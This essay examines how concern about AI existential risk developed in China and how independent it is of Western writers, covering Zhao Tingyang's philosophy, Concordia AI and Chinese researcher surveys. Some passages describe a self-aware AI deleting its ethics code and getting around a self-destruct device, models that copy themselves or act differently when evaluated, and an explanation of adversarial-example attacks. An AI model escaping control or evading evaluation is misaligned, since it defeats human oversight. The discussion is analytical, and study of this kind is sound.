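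Chinese sources often left out or softened what the American essays said about China. Rivalry between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. AI Era printed a timeline of the "AI 2027" scenario with every event involving China removed. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that omitted the paragraph naming the Communist Party as a threat but kept his general warning about authoritarian misuse of AI.

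Duff thinks that editors probably made these cuts themselves, because the originals are freely available in China and some outlets discussed the rivalry openly. Editors may also have had a commercial motive, if their readers care more about technology than geopolitics. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both see danger in a hostile state getting powerful AI first. With that part cut, Chinese readers are left mostly with the danger of losing control of AI, which is a smaller part of the argument in English.

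Coverage on this scale may also make future Chinese opinion weaker evidence of independent agreement. Duff suggests that commentators at outlets such as AI Era may influence officials and important staff at Chinese AI companies. If so, the next Chinese engineer to warn about loss of control may have read the same four essays as engineers in San Francisco. Their errors would then be more correlated than those of, say, Huang and Bostrom at the start of 2015.

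### Concordia AI

Ideas about AI risk also travel from China to the English-speaking world. Much of the exchange in both directions goes through Concordia AI, formerly Concordia Consulting, a small social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It also works with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its founder, Brian Tse, studied in Hong Kong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Harvard. According to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, he was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI safety.

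Tse has close ties to Oxford. He is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. Duff did his study on a GovAI fellowship. Tse's colleague Kwan Yee Ng is a research affiliate at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), according to AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, and helped write the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chairs. Before that she worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a well-known Chinese scholar of international relations. Tse was also a founding member of a cooperation network at BAAI, the Beijing laboratory Huang led.

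Concordia's people have translated writing on AI for Chinese readers and advised authors. GovAI's profile *Brian Tse* says that he wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, and was advising several AI authors on publishing in China. He also co-edited a book on AI governance for a university press in Shanghai. So some of the Western writing that Chinese researchers know reached them with help from someone who already shared the concern about AI risk.

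In the other direction, Concordia collects Chinese research, policy and expert opinion on AI safety and presents it in English. Tse handed out the first edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China* at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Ng described the view Concordia was answering: influential people in the West had claimed that China did not care about AI risks and was unlikely to act on them. Tse argues against the same claim in his *Time* article "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S."

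Concordia's evidence may be accurate but unrepresentative, for the same reason as Wasil and Durgin's. An organisation that looks for worried experts will find them, most easily those who use the terms its staff know from Oxford. Some foreigners also suspect that Chinese experts express concern only to mislead them. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* has a good answer, which is that most of the statements it discusses are in Chinese, many are from talks to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. It does acknowledge that some experts may talk about safety partly to be seen as members of a far-sighted global elite.

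The Peking University paper shows how the selection can mislead. Its warning about the default result comes from Bostrom's book. Tse and Ng both contributed to the paper's English translation, and the warning is the line from Peking University that Wasil and Durgin quote. An American who reads the quotation may mistake it for independent confirmation from Beijing of what Bostrom wrote in Oxford.

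## Zhao Tingyang and Chinese philosophy on superintelligence

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, was already known for a theory of world government when he published a long essay on the dangers of AI in 2018. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, devoted an issue of his newsletter to a translation of it. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding says he had never heard of Zhao until a friend shared the essay with him. A professor of political philosophy then told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Ding worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so the comparison in his title was a natural one for him, but Zhao's argument is less like Bostrom's than the title suggests.

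### The 2018 essay

Zhao separates the near-term dangers of AI from the long-term one. Ding lists four near-term worries, none of which involves a machine escaping control: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. Zhao distinguishes the car paradox from the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. In later writing he treats unemployment as temporary, because earlier technological revolutions created new jobs to replace the old ones. He worries more that people will lose the experience of working. If machines also provide every service, he expects people to stop needing one another and then to lose interest in one another.

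The long-term danger is superintelligence, which Zhao regards as a threat to human existence. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) argues that the danger will come from a machine's self-consciousness, not its abilities. AlphaGo Zero, for example, can beat anyone at Go but is not a threat. Present-day AI is a Turing machine, a model of a device that follows fixed rules step by step. In Zhao's view, such a machine cannot examine its own rules, so people can control it however powerful it becomes.

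A machine that could reflect on itself would be able to replace its rules. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book on the subject, Zhou writes that an AI that invented a universal language as expressive as human speech could use it to reinterpret and rebuild every program. Such an AI would also have free will, and could change both its own programs and society's norms to suit its needs.

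Zhao has little hope for alignment because people disagree about values, and a machine that learned one group's values would oppose everyone else. A self-aware machine would also have no reason to keep a code of ethics that served only humans, and Zhao expects it to delete the code as if it were a virus. He would prefer a superintelligence with no desires or values, which he likens to the Buddhist ideal of a mind without preferences. He thinks even a benevolent superintelligence would be a disaster, because people would have created a ruler over themselves and lost control of their own existence.

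Zhao doubts that improving a machine's abilities will eventually make it self-aware, and leaves the question to scientists. So he takes no firm position on whether superintelligence is feasible, and his claims about control and catastrophe are conditional on it.

The essay proposes three conditions for living safely with a superintelligence:

- Energy must be practically unlimited, for example from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines need not compete for it.
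- The system must contain a device that destroys it if it tries to modify its own program.
- The world must have a new political order, based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), that can restrain dangerous technology.

The energy condition fits badly with Zhao's theory of conflict. He says people fight over scarce resources and over power, and that power, unlike fresh air, is worth having only if others lack it. By that theory, a machine that wanted power could still fight for it even if energy were unlimited.

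Zhao later named the self-destruct device after Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He hopes a similar gap could prevent a machine from disarming the device, though he calls this a philosophical fancy. Gödel's theorem is about proofs and would not stop a machine from building a second machine without the device. Zhao points out that a clever enough system might get around the device, and that a deranged one might destroy itself after people had come to depend on it. He concludes that the only completely safe course is to ban all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

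### What Zhao shares with Western writers

When Zhao's essay appeared, Bostrom's book had been available in Chinese for three years, and *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's enthusiastic forecast of machines that surpass people, had been available since 2011. Zhao had clearly absorbed some of this debate. He uses the word "singularity" for the moment when a machine becomes self-aware, whereas Kurzweil meant a period of explosive technological change. He describes the idea of giving a machine human values as a popular thought experiment that perhaps began with Isaac Asimov, which suggests that he had learned of the alignment problem second-hand. A version of his argument published in English in 2021 mentions Turing, Gödel, Kant and several ancient Chinese thinkers, but not Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Russell.

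Zhao contradicts Bostrom on the main point, which is better evidence of independence than missing citations, since those don't prove it. Bostrom's argument does not need a conscious machine, and he expects a machine to protect its goal from anyone who tries to change it. Zhao thinks that only a self-aware machine is dangerous, and that it would discard the goals people gave it. His argument depends on consciousness, which was an unnecessary addition in the Peking University paper.

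His remedies are closer to Bostrom's. *Superintelligence* discusses tripwires that shut a system down when it does something suspicious, and also deliberately limiting its intelligence. But an automatic off switch is an obvious idea, so the similarity is only weak evidence of borrowing.

Zhao therefore reached his conclusion partly from his own premises, which makes his agreement more valuable than that of someone who summarises Bostrom. But some of those premises now look wrong. He wrote that a Turing machine asked for the last digit of pi would go on calculating forever, yet today's chatbots, which run on ordinary computers, answer that pi has no last digit.

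Zhao's view that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness also looks doubtful. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an American podcast episode about AI safety in China, discusses Chinese papers on models that copy themselves and models that behave differently when they are being evaluated. Either such models are already self-aware in Zhao's sense, or control can fail without self-awareness. Either way, he was too relaxed about ordinary AI. Correcting this mistake makes his overall worry more plausible, but if control can fail without self-awareness, the reason for worry is Bostrom's, not Zhao's.

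### Whether *tianxia* is a reason to expect danger

*Tianxia* is the part of the essay that most clearly comes from Zhao's earlier work. He set out the theory in a 2005 book, nine years before *Superintelligence*, as an answer to conflict between states. It has three main principles. The whole world becomes one political unit, so that no country is an outsider onto which others can shift their burdens. Its members put avoiding harm to one another ahead of maximising their own gains. And whenever one person becomes better off, everyone else must too. Zhao calls this Confucian improvement and considers it better than the economists' Pareto improvement, which requires only that nobody else becomes worse off.

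Zhao connects his *tianxia* theory to AI with an argument about collective choice. A company or government may gain by developing a risky technology even when everyone would be safer if all of them stopped. Individually sensible decisions can therefore be bad for humanity, and Zhao thinks democratic voting does not solve this problem. Zhou reports that Zhao believes only a *tianxia* system can manage the world's technological risks. Western writers describe the same problem as an AI race, and Bostrom has argued that surviving some future inventions may require much stronger global governance. Zhao and Western writers both explain the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, so on this point they draw on a common source.

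By Goldman's condition, Zhao's recommendation of *tianxia* adds almost no evidence that AI is dangerous, because he would be about equally likely to make it whether or not AI is dangerous. He recommended *tianxia* before he wrote about superintelligence, and would presumably still recommend it if AI turned out to be harmless. The argument about collective choice is more useful, since it suggests that if dangerous AI is possible, someone will probably build it. But it does not show that such AI is possible, or that it would be hard to control.

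Zhao also draws on *shengsheng* (生生), an idea from the *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination text that became a Confucian classic. The term roughly means the flourishing and continuation of life. Zhao argues that this is the purpose of all human invention, so people must never develop a technology that could destroy the species. This rule supports acting urgently even if the chance of disaster is small, but someone still has to show that there is a danger.

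The political theorist Ren Jiantao shares Zhao's fear that existing politics cannot cope with coming technology, but he proposes a different remedy. According to Reading the China Dream, a website that translates Chinese intellectuals, Ren supports constitutional rule and draws on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. He worries that China may enjoy its recent rise and put off dealing with the problem, and he calls for more and better democracy. Zhao and Ren each recommend the kind of politics they already favoured, so their remedies reflect their political theories more than they reflect AI.

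### Confucian and Daoist reasons for less alarm

Other scholars have drawn calmer conclusions from the same traditions. Bing Song, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American research institute, edited the 2021 collection *Intelligence and Wisdom*. *New Book*, a post on the Chinese-philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, lists chapters by Zhao and eight other scholars, some of whom work outside China. According to the Berggruen Institute, the Chinese edition also included a chapter by the computer scientist Zeng Yi on a harmonious society of humans and AI.

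Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, writes that existential risk from AI has caused much less panic in China than in the West, and traces this to three features of Chinese thought. First, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above everything else. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so a digital mind could be one more kind of superior being, and some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AI as a possible companion or friend. Second, the *Book of Changes* teaches that everything is always changing, which makes an uncertain future seem more normal. Third, all three traditions value self-examination, so their followers tend to look for the cause of the problem in people.

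In an essay in the magazine Noema, Song describes Confucian scholars as apparently the most alarmed of China's philosophers, because of AI's effect on family relationships and the care of the old. Duty to one's family is the foundation of Confucian ethics, so a robot that looks after an elderly parent threatens it directly. This worry is serious and has local origins, but it is unrelated to losing control of AI.

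Song offers no survey showing that people in China are calmer, or that tradition is the reason. Decades of rising incomes could also make people optimistic about technology. Much of what she describes affects how people feel about a danger, not whether they believe in it. A Daoist who accepts constant change could remain calm while believing that superintelligence will end humanity. That calm is equally likely whether AI is dangerous or harmless, so it isn't evidence against the risk. Song also reports that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will become more intelligent than people. This is real disagreement about whether superintelligence is feasible, but she does not give their reasons.

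Song finds openness to change in the *Book of Changes*, while Zhao finds an absolute limit on technology. Because the book supports both views, it cannot explain why one reader is alarmed and another is not. Treating Zhao's fear as representative of an ancient tradition would therefore be a mistake.

Chenyang Li, a philosopher in Singapore who also contributed to Song's collection, disagrees with Zhao about human nature and machine ethics. In a story from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, a gardener refuses to water his plants with a machine because he believes ingenious devices give people ingenious minds and destroy their simplicity. Li replies that this matters only if simplicity is essential to being human. He doubts that humans have any fixed essence and thinks we should celebrate the changes AI brings to human life.

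Li also sketches two Confucian ways to make AI ethical. The ancient philosopher Mencius thought people are born with a heart that responds to others' suffering, which suggests giving a machine an overriding principle against causing harm. Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought people become good only by learning society's rules, which suggests giving a machine rules to obey. Li prefers Mencius's approach for robots that care for people, and Xunzi's for many other uses. But he does not explain why a superintelligence would keep either the principle or the rules, which is where Zhao expects every such plan to fail.

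Some Chinese philosophers barely rely on the classics for their views of AI. Han Shuifa (2019), of Peking University, wrote in *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity. But Han rejected pessimism, arguing that people become more intelligent as they invent better machines and can consciously direct their own evolution.

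Chinese philosophers have argued in public that AI calls for hope, so Zhao was probably not just repeating what his position required. That makes his view somewhat better evidence. The contributors to *Intelligence and Wisdom* were less independent in choosing their subject, since Li's chapter answers questions that the Berggruen Institute proposed, but their answers differ too much for the institute to have dictated them.

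### Whether the philosophy reaches AI researchers

Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and asked several people whether there was a distinctively Chinese approach to alignment. At the Temple of Confucius in Beijing, a Chinese AI had told him that Confucius's descendants still performed rituals in his honour after 79 generations. This led Labenz to wonder whether an AI could grow into a Confucian tradition, much as Anthropic, which sponsored the episode, hopes its model Claude will grow into the character described in its constitution. Nobody could point him to any such work. One professor said theirs was probably the generation in Chinese history "weakest on this traditional philosophy", because they were all engineers.

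This single remark by an anonymous professor cannot show how a whole generation thinks, but it does fit Labenz's broader finding that Chinese AI safety researchers mostly wanted clear rules that a system would follow reliably, and had little interest in giving it a character. That preference may not come from Xunzi, since engineers everywhere like clear rules and Labenz reports nobody who traced it to him.

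Labenz was wrong, though, to conclude that nobody was working on the idea. Li's proposals had been in print for five years. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist in Beijing, uses Confucian language for his own research. A month before Labenz's trip, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) announced a book by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University in Shanghai. Yang proposes a "Fenggu agent" as an ideal for coexistence between humans and machines. *Fenggu* (风骨, "wind and bone") is a traditional term for strength and integrity in a person or a piece of writing. If the people Labenz met were typical, AI researchers have not taken up such ideas from Chinese philosophers.

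Yang's reasons for concern are much less traditional than this remedy. The announcement cites warnings from Bengio and from Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman of OpenAI. It also gives Yang's view that a system could cause disaster by pursuing human goals without limit, as Wiener and Bostrom had argued, and that malice is not the main threat. Zhao, who recommended the book, added that every response to superintelligence has shortcomings and may fail.

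## A 2021 survey of Chinese researchers and students

Huang and Zhao are known for their views on AI because those views were striking, so their writings do not show how common such fears were among Chinese researchers. In 2021 Zeng Yi, who wrote about a harmonious society of humans and AI for Song's collection, surveyed more than a thousand people in China about these fears.

Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation in Beijing, where he works on brain-inspired AI and directs a centre for AI ethics and governance. He also founded the Center for Long-term AI, where his co-author Kang Sun works. By 2023 he was a member of a national committee on AI governance and a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics.

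### Who answered, and what they said

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, published by Zeng and Sun in May 2023, reports 1,032 valid responses to an online questionnaire that ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Their team posted the 13 questions publicly and shared them on WeChat. Responses were anonymous, and people could skip questions. The team also invited 63 experts through BAAI and three Chinese professional societies for computing, AI and automation. These experts held honours such as fellowships from the four organisations. Huang joined the early discussions and helped the team reach the organisations.

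Zeng and Sun describe the respondents as mainly young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields, but only 29%, about 300 people, were AI scholars or developers. Another 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% came from the humanities and social sciences, and the remaining 38% had other professions. The results therefore reflect the views of educated people with some interest in AI more than those of AI researchers.

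The questionnaire defined strong AI as AI that equals humans in every respect (AGI) or surpasses them (superintelligence). Unlike the Peking University paper from the same summer, it did not mention consciousness.

| Statement | All respondents | Those with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI is achievable | over 76% | 80.65% |
| People should develop strong AI | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68.41% | 72.13% |
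| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | about 69% | 69.35% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | about 69% | 75.81% |

The two questions about coexistence reflect Zeng's interest in symbiosis, a future in which humans and AI live together and both benefit. Some respondents wrote that success would depend mainly on humans.

Many people must have given answers that seem to conflict. If nearly everyone answered every question, at least 45% said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that people should develop it, and at least 37% said both that it poses such a risk and that it can live in harmony with us. These people probably meant that disaster was possible, since they cannot have meant that it was likely by default, as the Peking University paper says. Song's impression that existential risk causes little panic in China may therefore be right,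 but the calm does not seem to come from disbelief in the risk.

### How much the percentages show

The questionnaire asked for a yes or no answer, so the 68% figure does not show how likely the respondents thought a catastrophe was. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could answer yes, as could someone who thought it almost certain. The question also raised the possibility of catastrophe itself, so a person who had never worried about strong AI could read it, think of a way things might go wrong, and agree.

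The sample was not random either. People who answer a questionnaire from an AI ethics centre, or get it from a friend who works there, may be more worried or more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. Zeng and Sun do not say how many people saw the questionnaire and ignored it, so nobody can estimate the size of the bias.

The figure for experts with honours appears to be based on 44 people out of 61. Even a random sample of 61 leading AI researchers in China would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the four-point gap between these experts and everyone else could easily be chance. Zeng and Sun also found that people in AI were less likely than people in other fields to see an existential risk. The survey is therefore not good evidence that expertise made people more worried.

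The most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that 89% chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, and suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones. But the 89% includes everyone who gave any date, so it shows only that roughly a tenth did not expect strong AI ever to arrive. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, a report on a later poll of Chinese students, wrongly write that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120.

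The survey asked the experts with honours to name the highest animal level that autonomous AI would reach by 2030. Autonomous AI meant AI that can adapt to challenges in its surroundings. The most common animal chosen was the fruit fly (21%), followed by the rat (16%). Another 27% thought there would be no autonomous AI by then, and only three people, about 5%, expected it to reach the human level. Most of these experts saw a danger in strong AI but thought it was far away, so their answers give little support to the claim that action is urgent.

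### Where the respondents' fears came from

Zeng and Sun argue that the early date is an advantage, because fewer people had heard of strong AI in 2021, so the answers better reflect what respondents originally thought. They are right that neither ChatGPT nor the international statements of 2023 can explain the results. Respondents also answered anonymously to a Chinese team, so they were unlikely to be trying to impress foreigners.

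But the 2021 survey came too late to rule out Western influence. Hawking and Elon Musk had made headlines with their warnings in 2014, and Bostrom's book had been on sale in Chinese for six years. AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, had beaten the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, in 2017. Zeng and Sun also framed the survey with foreign material. All seven of their references are in English, including a survey of experts that Bostrom co-wrote and news stories about Musk, Hawking and Gates.

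Films and novels had spread the idea too. In 2015 Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science in Shanghai, used the French film *Lucy*, whose heroine's mind grows very quickly, to illustrate how strong AI might turn into superintelligence. If people lost control, he said, the loss would begin with strong AI and be complete with superintelligence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that Chinese AI researchers have read the science fiction and heard the predictions of doom.

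The respondents' reasons fit this background. When asked what risks strong AI posed, they most often wrote that people would be unable to control it. Some wrote of machines that would enslave, rule or replace humans, or of "machine tyranny", which are familiar plots from American films. The experts with honours mentioned self-awareness and competition with humans for resources. Bostrom also writes about competition for resources, and self-awareness is a standard turning point in films and central to Zhao's argument.

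Other answers are harder to trace to Hollywood or Oxford. One reason experts gave was the lack of trustworthy guarantees, which is how an engineer might put the problem. Another was that strong AI might attack people who did not share its ideology, which resembles Zhao's fear that a machine with one group's values would oppose everyone else. Respondents also named its unlimited lifespan. Many worried about unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor, neither of which involves losing control of AI.

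These are phrases, not arguments, so they cannot show whether anyone had tested the idea before accepting it. Film-makers show machines rebelling because it makes a good story, whether or not real machines are dangerous, so by Goldman's condition a respondent who learned the fear from films adds no evidence. The large sample does not help much, because if the respondents' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, all 1,032 of them would count as about ten independent people under the formula for the effective number. The survey is also not fully separate from the Peking University paper, since Huang contributed to both.

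The survey does at least establish that by mid-2021 a large number of educated people in China, including dozens of recognised experts, were willing to say that strong AI could threaten humanity. Their answers are evidence against the view that Chinese concern began as a response to the Western statements of 2023.

### Researchers educated in Asia

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run several surveys of AI researchers with better sampling. It writes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, describes the subject only vaguely in the invitation, and records how many reply. Critics point out that it has a particular interest in existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for much Western AI safety research, funded its work on the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

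The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who had taken their first degree in Asia expected an even chance of this within 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected an even chance within 74. The figures for China and the United States alone were 28 and 76 years. The Chinese respondents therefore expected such machines much sooner than the Americans did, the reverse of what Zeng and Sun inferred from their own survey.

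The gap between regions persisted in 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents educated in Asia expected machines to reach this level 11 years sooner than everyone else did. They also appeared more worried about extinction. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10%, against 5% for people educated in North America or Europe.

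But the same survey asked everyone to divide 100% among five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for an extremely bad outcome, "e.g. human extinction", was 5% for both Asia and North America. The median for an extremely good outcome was 15% for Asia and 10% for North America. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The 2022 results do not show a clear pattern either. In a comment on Grace (2023), a post about those results, a reader who had averaged the answers by region reported little difference overall, with high probabilities of disaster somewhat more common among North Americans. These data do not establish whether Asian researchers are more or less worried than Western ones.

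These surveys are also a poor test of independence. "Asia" combines China with India, Japan and the rest of the region, and respondents were grouped by where they took their first degree. As Grace and colleagues noted in 2017, many of the Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere to study or work. They published in English at the same conferences as the Americans, and some presumably worked in the same laboratories. AI Impacts has a much better sample of researchers than Zeng and Sun do, but its Asian respondents had probably had more contact with Western ideas than theirs.

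### What people worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities of extinction, because they think this treats people who know how AI works as if they could foresee its future, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In mid-2024 they instead asked 4,260 researchers around the world an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. About 8% of those who gave their country worked in China, but the published percentages combine all countries, and the questionnaire was only in English.

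This does not contradict the other surveys. The same researcher could say that strong AI poses an existential risk, put the chance of extinction at 5%, and worry most about fake news. The open-ended question records only people's top concern, so it misses anyone who would rank extinction second. Still, the answers are a reason not to read 68% as the share of Chinese respondents who thought much about extinction without being prompted.

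Public data on Chinese opinion remain scarce. The most relevant newer poll is Corvino and Li's April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, conducted through message boards that only current students can use. 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, while 64% disagreed. Misaligned AI came last among the listed possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

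The 68% and 17% figures come from different questions, so they don't show that concern fell over the three years. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, which by definition is at least as intelligent as people. The students were asked about AI in general, and only half of them expected it ever to become more intelligent than humans. Their answers also depended on the wording. When they ranked a list of AI risks, existential risk received the second-highest number of first places, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

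Zeng's Center for Long-term AI ran another poll after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause. According to Corvino and Li, 27% of its Chinese respondents supported the pause, and 91% wanted a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance. Zeng defended the call for a pause, yet his centre published results that gave his position little support, which is some reason to trust its earlier survey.

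### Zeng's two routes to catastrophe

Zeng signed the 2023 "Statement on AI Risk" and explained his reasons that June in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, an essay from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, published it under another title. The essay describes two ways AI might endanger human existence.

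The long-term route is the familiar one in which a superintelligence might view humans as ants and compete with them for resources. Zeng attributes this worry to "many" people and thinks research begun now might deal with it in time.

He considers the short-term route, which does not require AGI, more urgent. In his view, present AI processes information without real understanding, so it makes mistakes that people cannot predict. If one of its operations threatened human survival, it would not recognise the danger, because it does not know what humans are or what death is. People might not notice in time to stop it. AI could also worsen existing hostility and prejudice, and people could misuse it, for example in autonomous weapons.

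Zeng thinks a machine could be dangerous because it does not understand what it is doing, while Bostrom worries about a machine that is extremely competent. Zeng tries to build machines that think like brains, which gives him a professional reason to notice what other machines lack, so his argument may well come from his own field. It could be right even if Bostrom is wrong about how a superintelligence would behave, which makes Zeng's agreement more valuable than another summary of *Superintelligence*.

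Zeng does not explain, though, how one mistake would affect all of humanity. It could do so only if people had already given AI control of something that could kill billions, or had connected so many systems that they failed together. His premise that AI understands nothing also favours his own research, since it implies that the world needs AI with real understanding. The premise is harder to defend now than it was in 2023. His conclusion may not need it, because a system that understands what death is can still make a fatal mistake.

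## Three Chinese computer scientists who argued from their own field

Zeng based his short-term worry on something he noticed about machines in his own research. Three other Chinese computer scientists also drew conclusions about advanced AI from their technical work, but very different ones. Zhang Bo says people have already lost control of quite simple machines. Zhou Zhihua thinks nobody should try to build strong AI. Song-Chun Zhu wants to build AGI but thinks most companies trying to do so have chosen the wrong method.

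### Zhang Bo and unreliable networks

Zhang helped found Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978 and is dean of its AI institute. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that he divides AI into three generations. First-generation programs followed rules written by people, which made them rigid and limited. Second-generation programs learn from data. They include deep learning networks, which have many layers of simple units. Zhang says these networks lack explainability, controllability and robustness, meaning that they may fail when their input changes slightly. He wants a third generation that combines human knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power.

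The best-known evidence that networks lack robustness is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network fail. Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues described the effect in 2013. In a later case, a network correctly recognised a panda in a photograph, but after researchers altered the photograph in ways people could not see, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

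An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel. A loss function, L, measures how wrong the network's answer is. An attacker who can see inside the network works out whether raising or lowering each number would increase the loss, and then moves every number a little in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one. The gradient, ∇ₓL, measures how the loss changes with each number in x, and ε is a step too small for people to notice.

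The tiny steps matter because they all push the same way. A simple network might multiply each of n numbers by a weight of size m and add up the results. An attack that changes each number by ε then shifts the total by εmn. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the total by only εm√n. For a common picture size, 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, n is 150,528, so the attack shifts the total about 388 times as far as the noise does. Real networks are more complicated, but the example suggests how a network can pass many ordinary tests and still fail on a picture that looks normal.

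Zhang drew on findings like these in a speech at a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still "so rudimentary".

Zhang seems to use "control" to mean that engineers can get the behaviour they intended and know when they will not. A classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon fails that standard, but anyone can switch it off, so it is not out of control in the sense used in the AI risk debate. His remedies also suit ordinary engineering. To prevent accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluation, supervision of the whole process from research to use, and plans for repairing the damage. For deliberate misuse, he recommended law and public pressure. He thought deepfake fraud was already a serious problem, but dismissed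 the risk that people would use AI to create weapons.

Zhang also comes closer to the Western concern by arguing that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative, so people cannot have both full intelligence and full obedience. If engineers cannot control networks with little intelligence, and more intelligence requires more freedom, control should become harder as machines improve. This argument does not require a machine with fixed goals or a desire for power, so it could be right even if Bostrom's is wrong. The weak step is the assumption that the old failures will remain as machines become more intelligent. People are more intelligent than image classifiers and are not fooled by the altered panda, so greater intelligence may cure some kinds of unreliability.

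Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that control is difficult. Zhang has also warned that AI with "subjective consciousness" could have catastrophic consequences, and that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, but he does not derive either warning from the research on robustness. In the Wuzhen speech, he also assumed that the audience already knew the story of clever robots escaping control, which he probably learned from the same sources as everyone else.

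The technical part is not purely Chinese either. Zhang spent two years at the University of Illinois while helping to set up the Tsinghua group, though this was decades before a Western AI safety community existed to influence him. His three generations also resemble a scheme from DARPA, the US military research agency, which divides AI into rule-based, statistical and autonomous phases. Tan (2018) described that scheme to China's legislature in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Zhang very likely knew of it, because he headed the task force behind the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China* (2019). But the first two stages follow the history of the field, and anyone who knew that history might have divided it in the same place.

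Chinese researchers have also tested the American discovery. In 2017 a Tsinghua team won all three parts of an international competition on attacking and defending image classifiers. They would have found out if the effect had been limited to a few American networks. A commenter on *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* searched a Georgetown University map of scientific research and found only eight groups of AI safety papers in which China's share was above 10%. Three were about adversarial attacks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and another was about explainability. Chinese safety research was therefore strongest on the weaknesses Zhang complains about.

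Zhang has a financial reason to complain about these failures, since he is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. The failures are easy to reproduce, so his interest doesn't cast doubt on them, but readers have more reason to be careful about his judgment of how much they matter.

### Zhou Zhihua's advice to leave strong AI alone

Zhou Zhihua, who founded a machine learning laboratory at Nanjing University, went further in a 2018 article for the China Computer Federation, a professional society, arguing that researchers should not pursue strong AI even if it is possible. In the central passage, he wrote that the day strong AI emerges will probably be when humanity faces its greatest survival crisis, so serious researchers who believe their efforts will succeed "should not touch strong AI" (English wording from slides on the Future of Life Institute website,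 2019).

Zhou states that researchers who expect to succeed at strong AI are helping to cause the crisis. Zhou does not add that those who do not expect to succeed have no good reason to work on it, but this follows easily. Together, the two points mean that nobody should work on strong AI, whether or not it is feasible.

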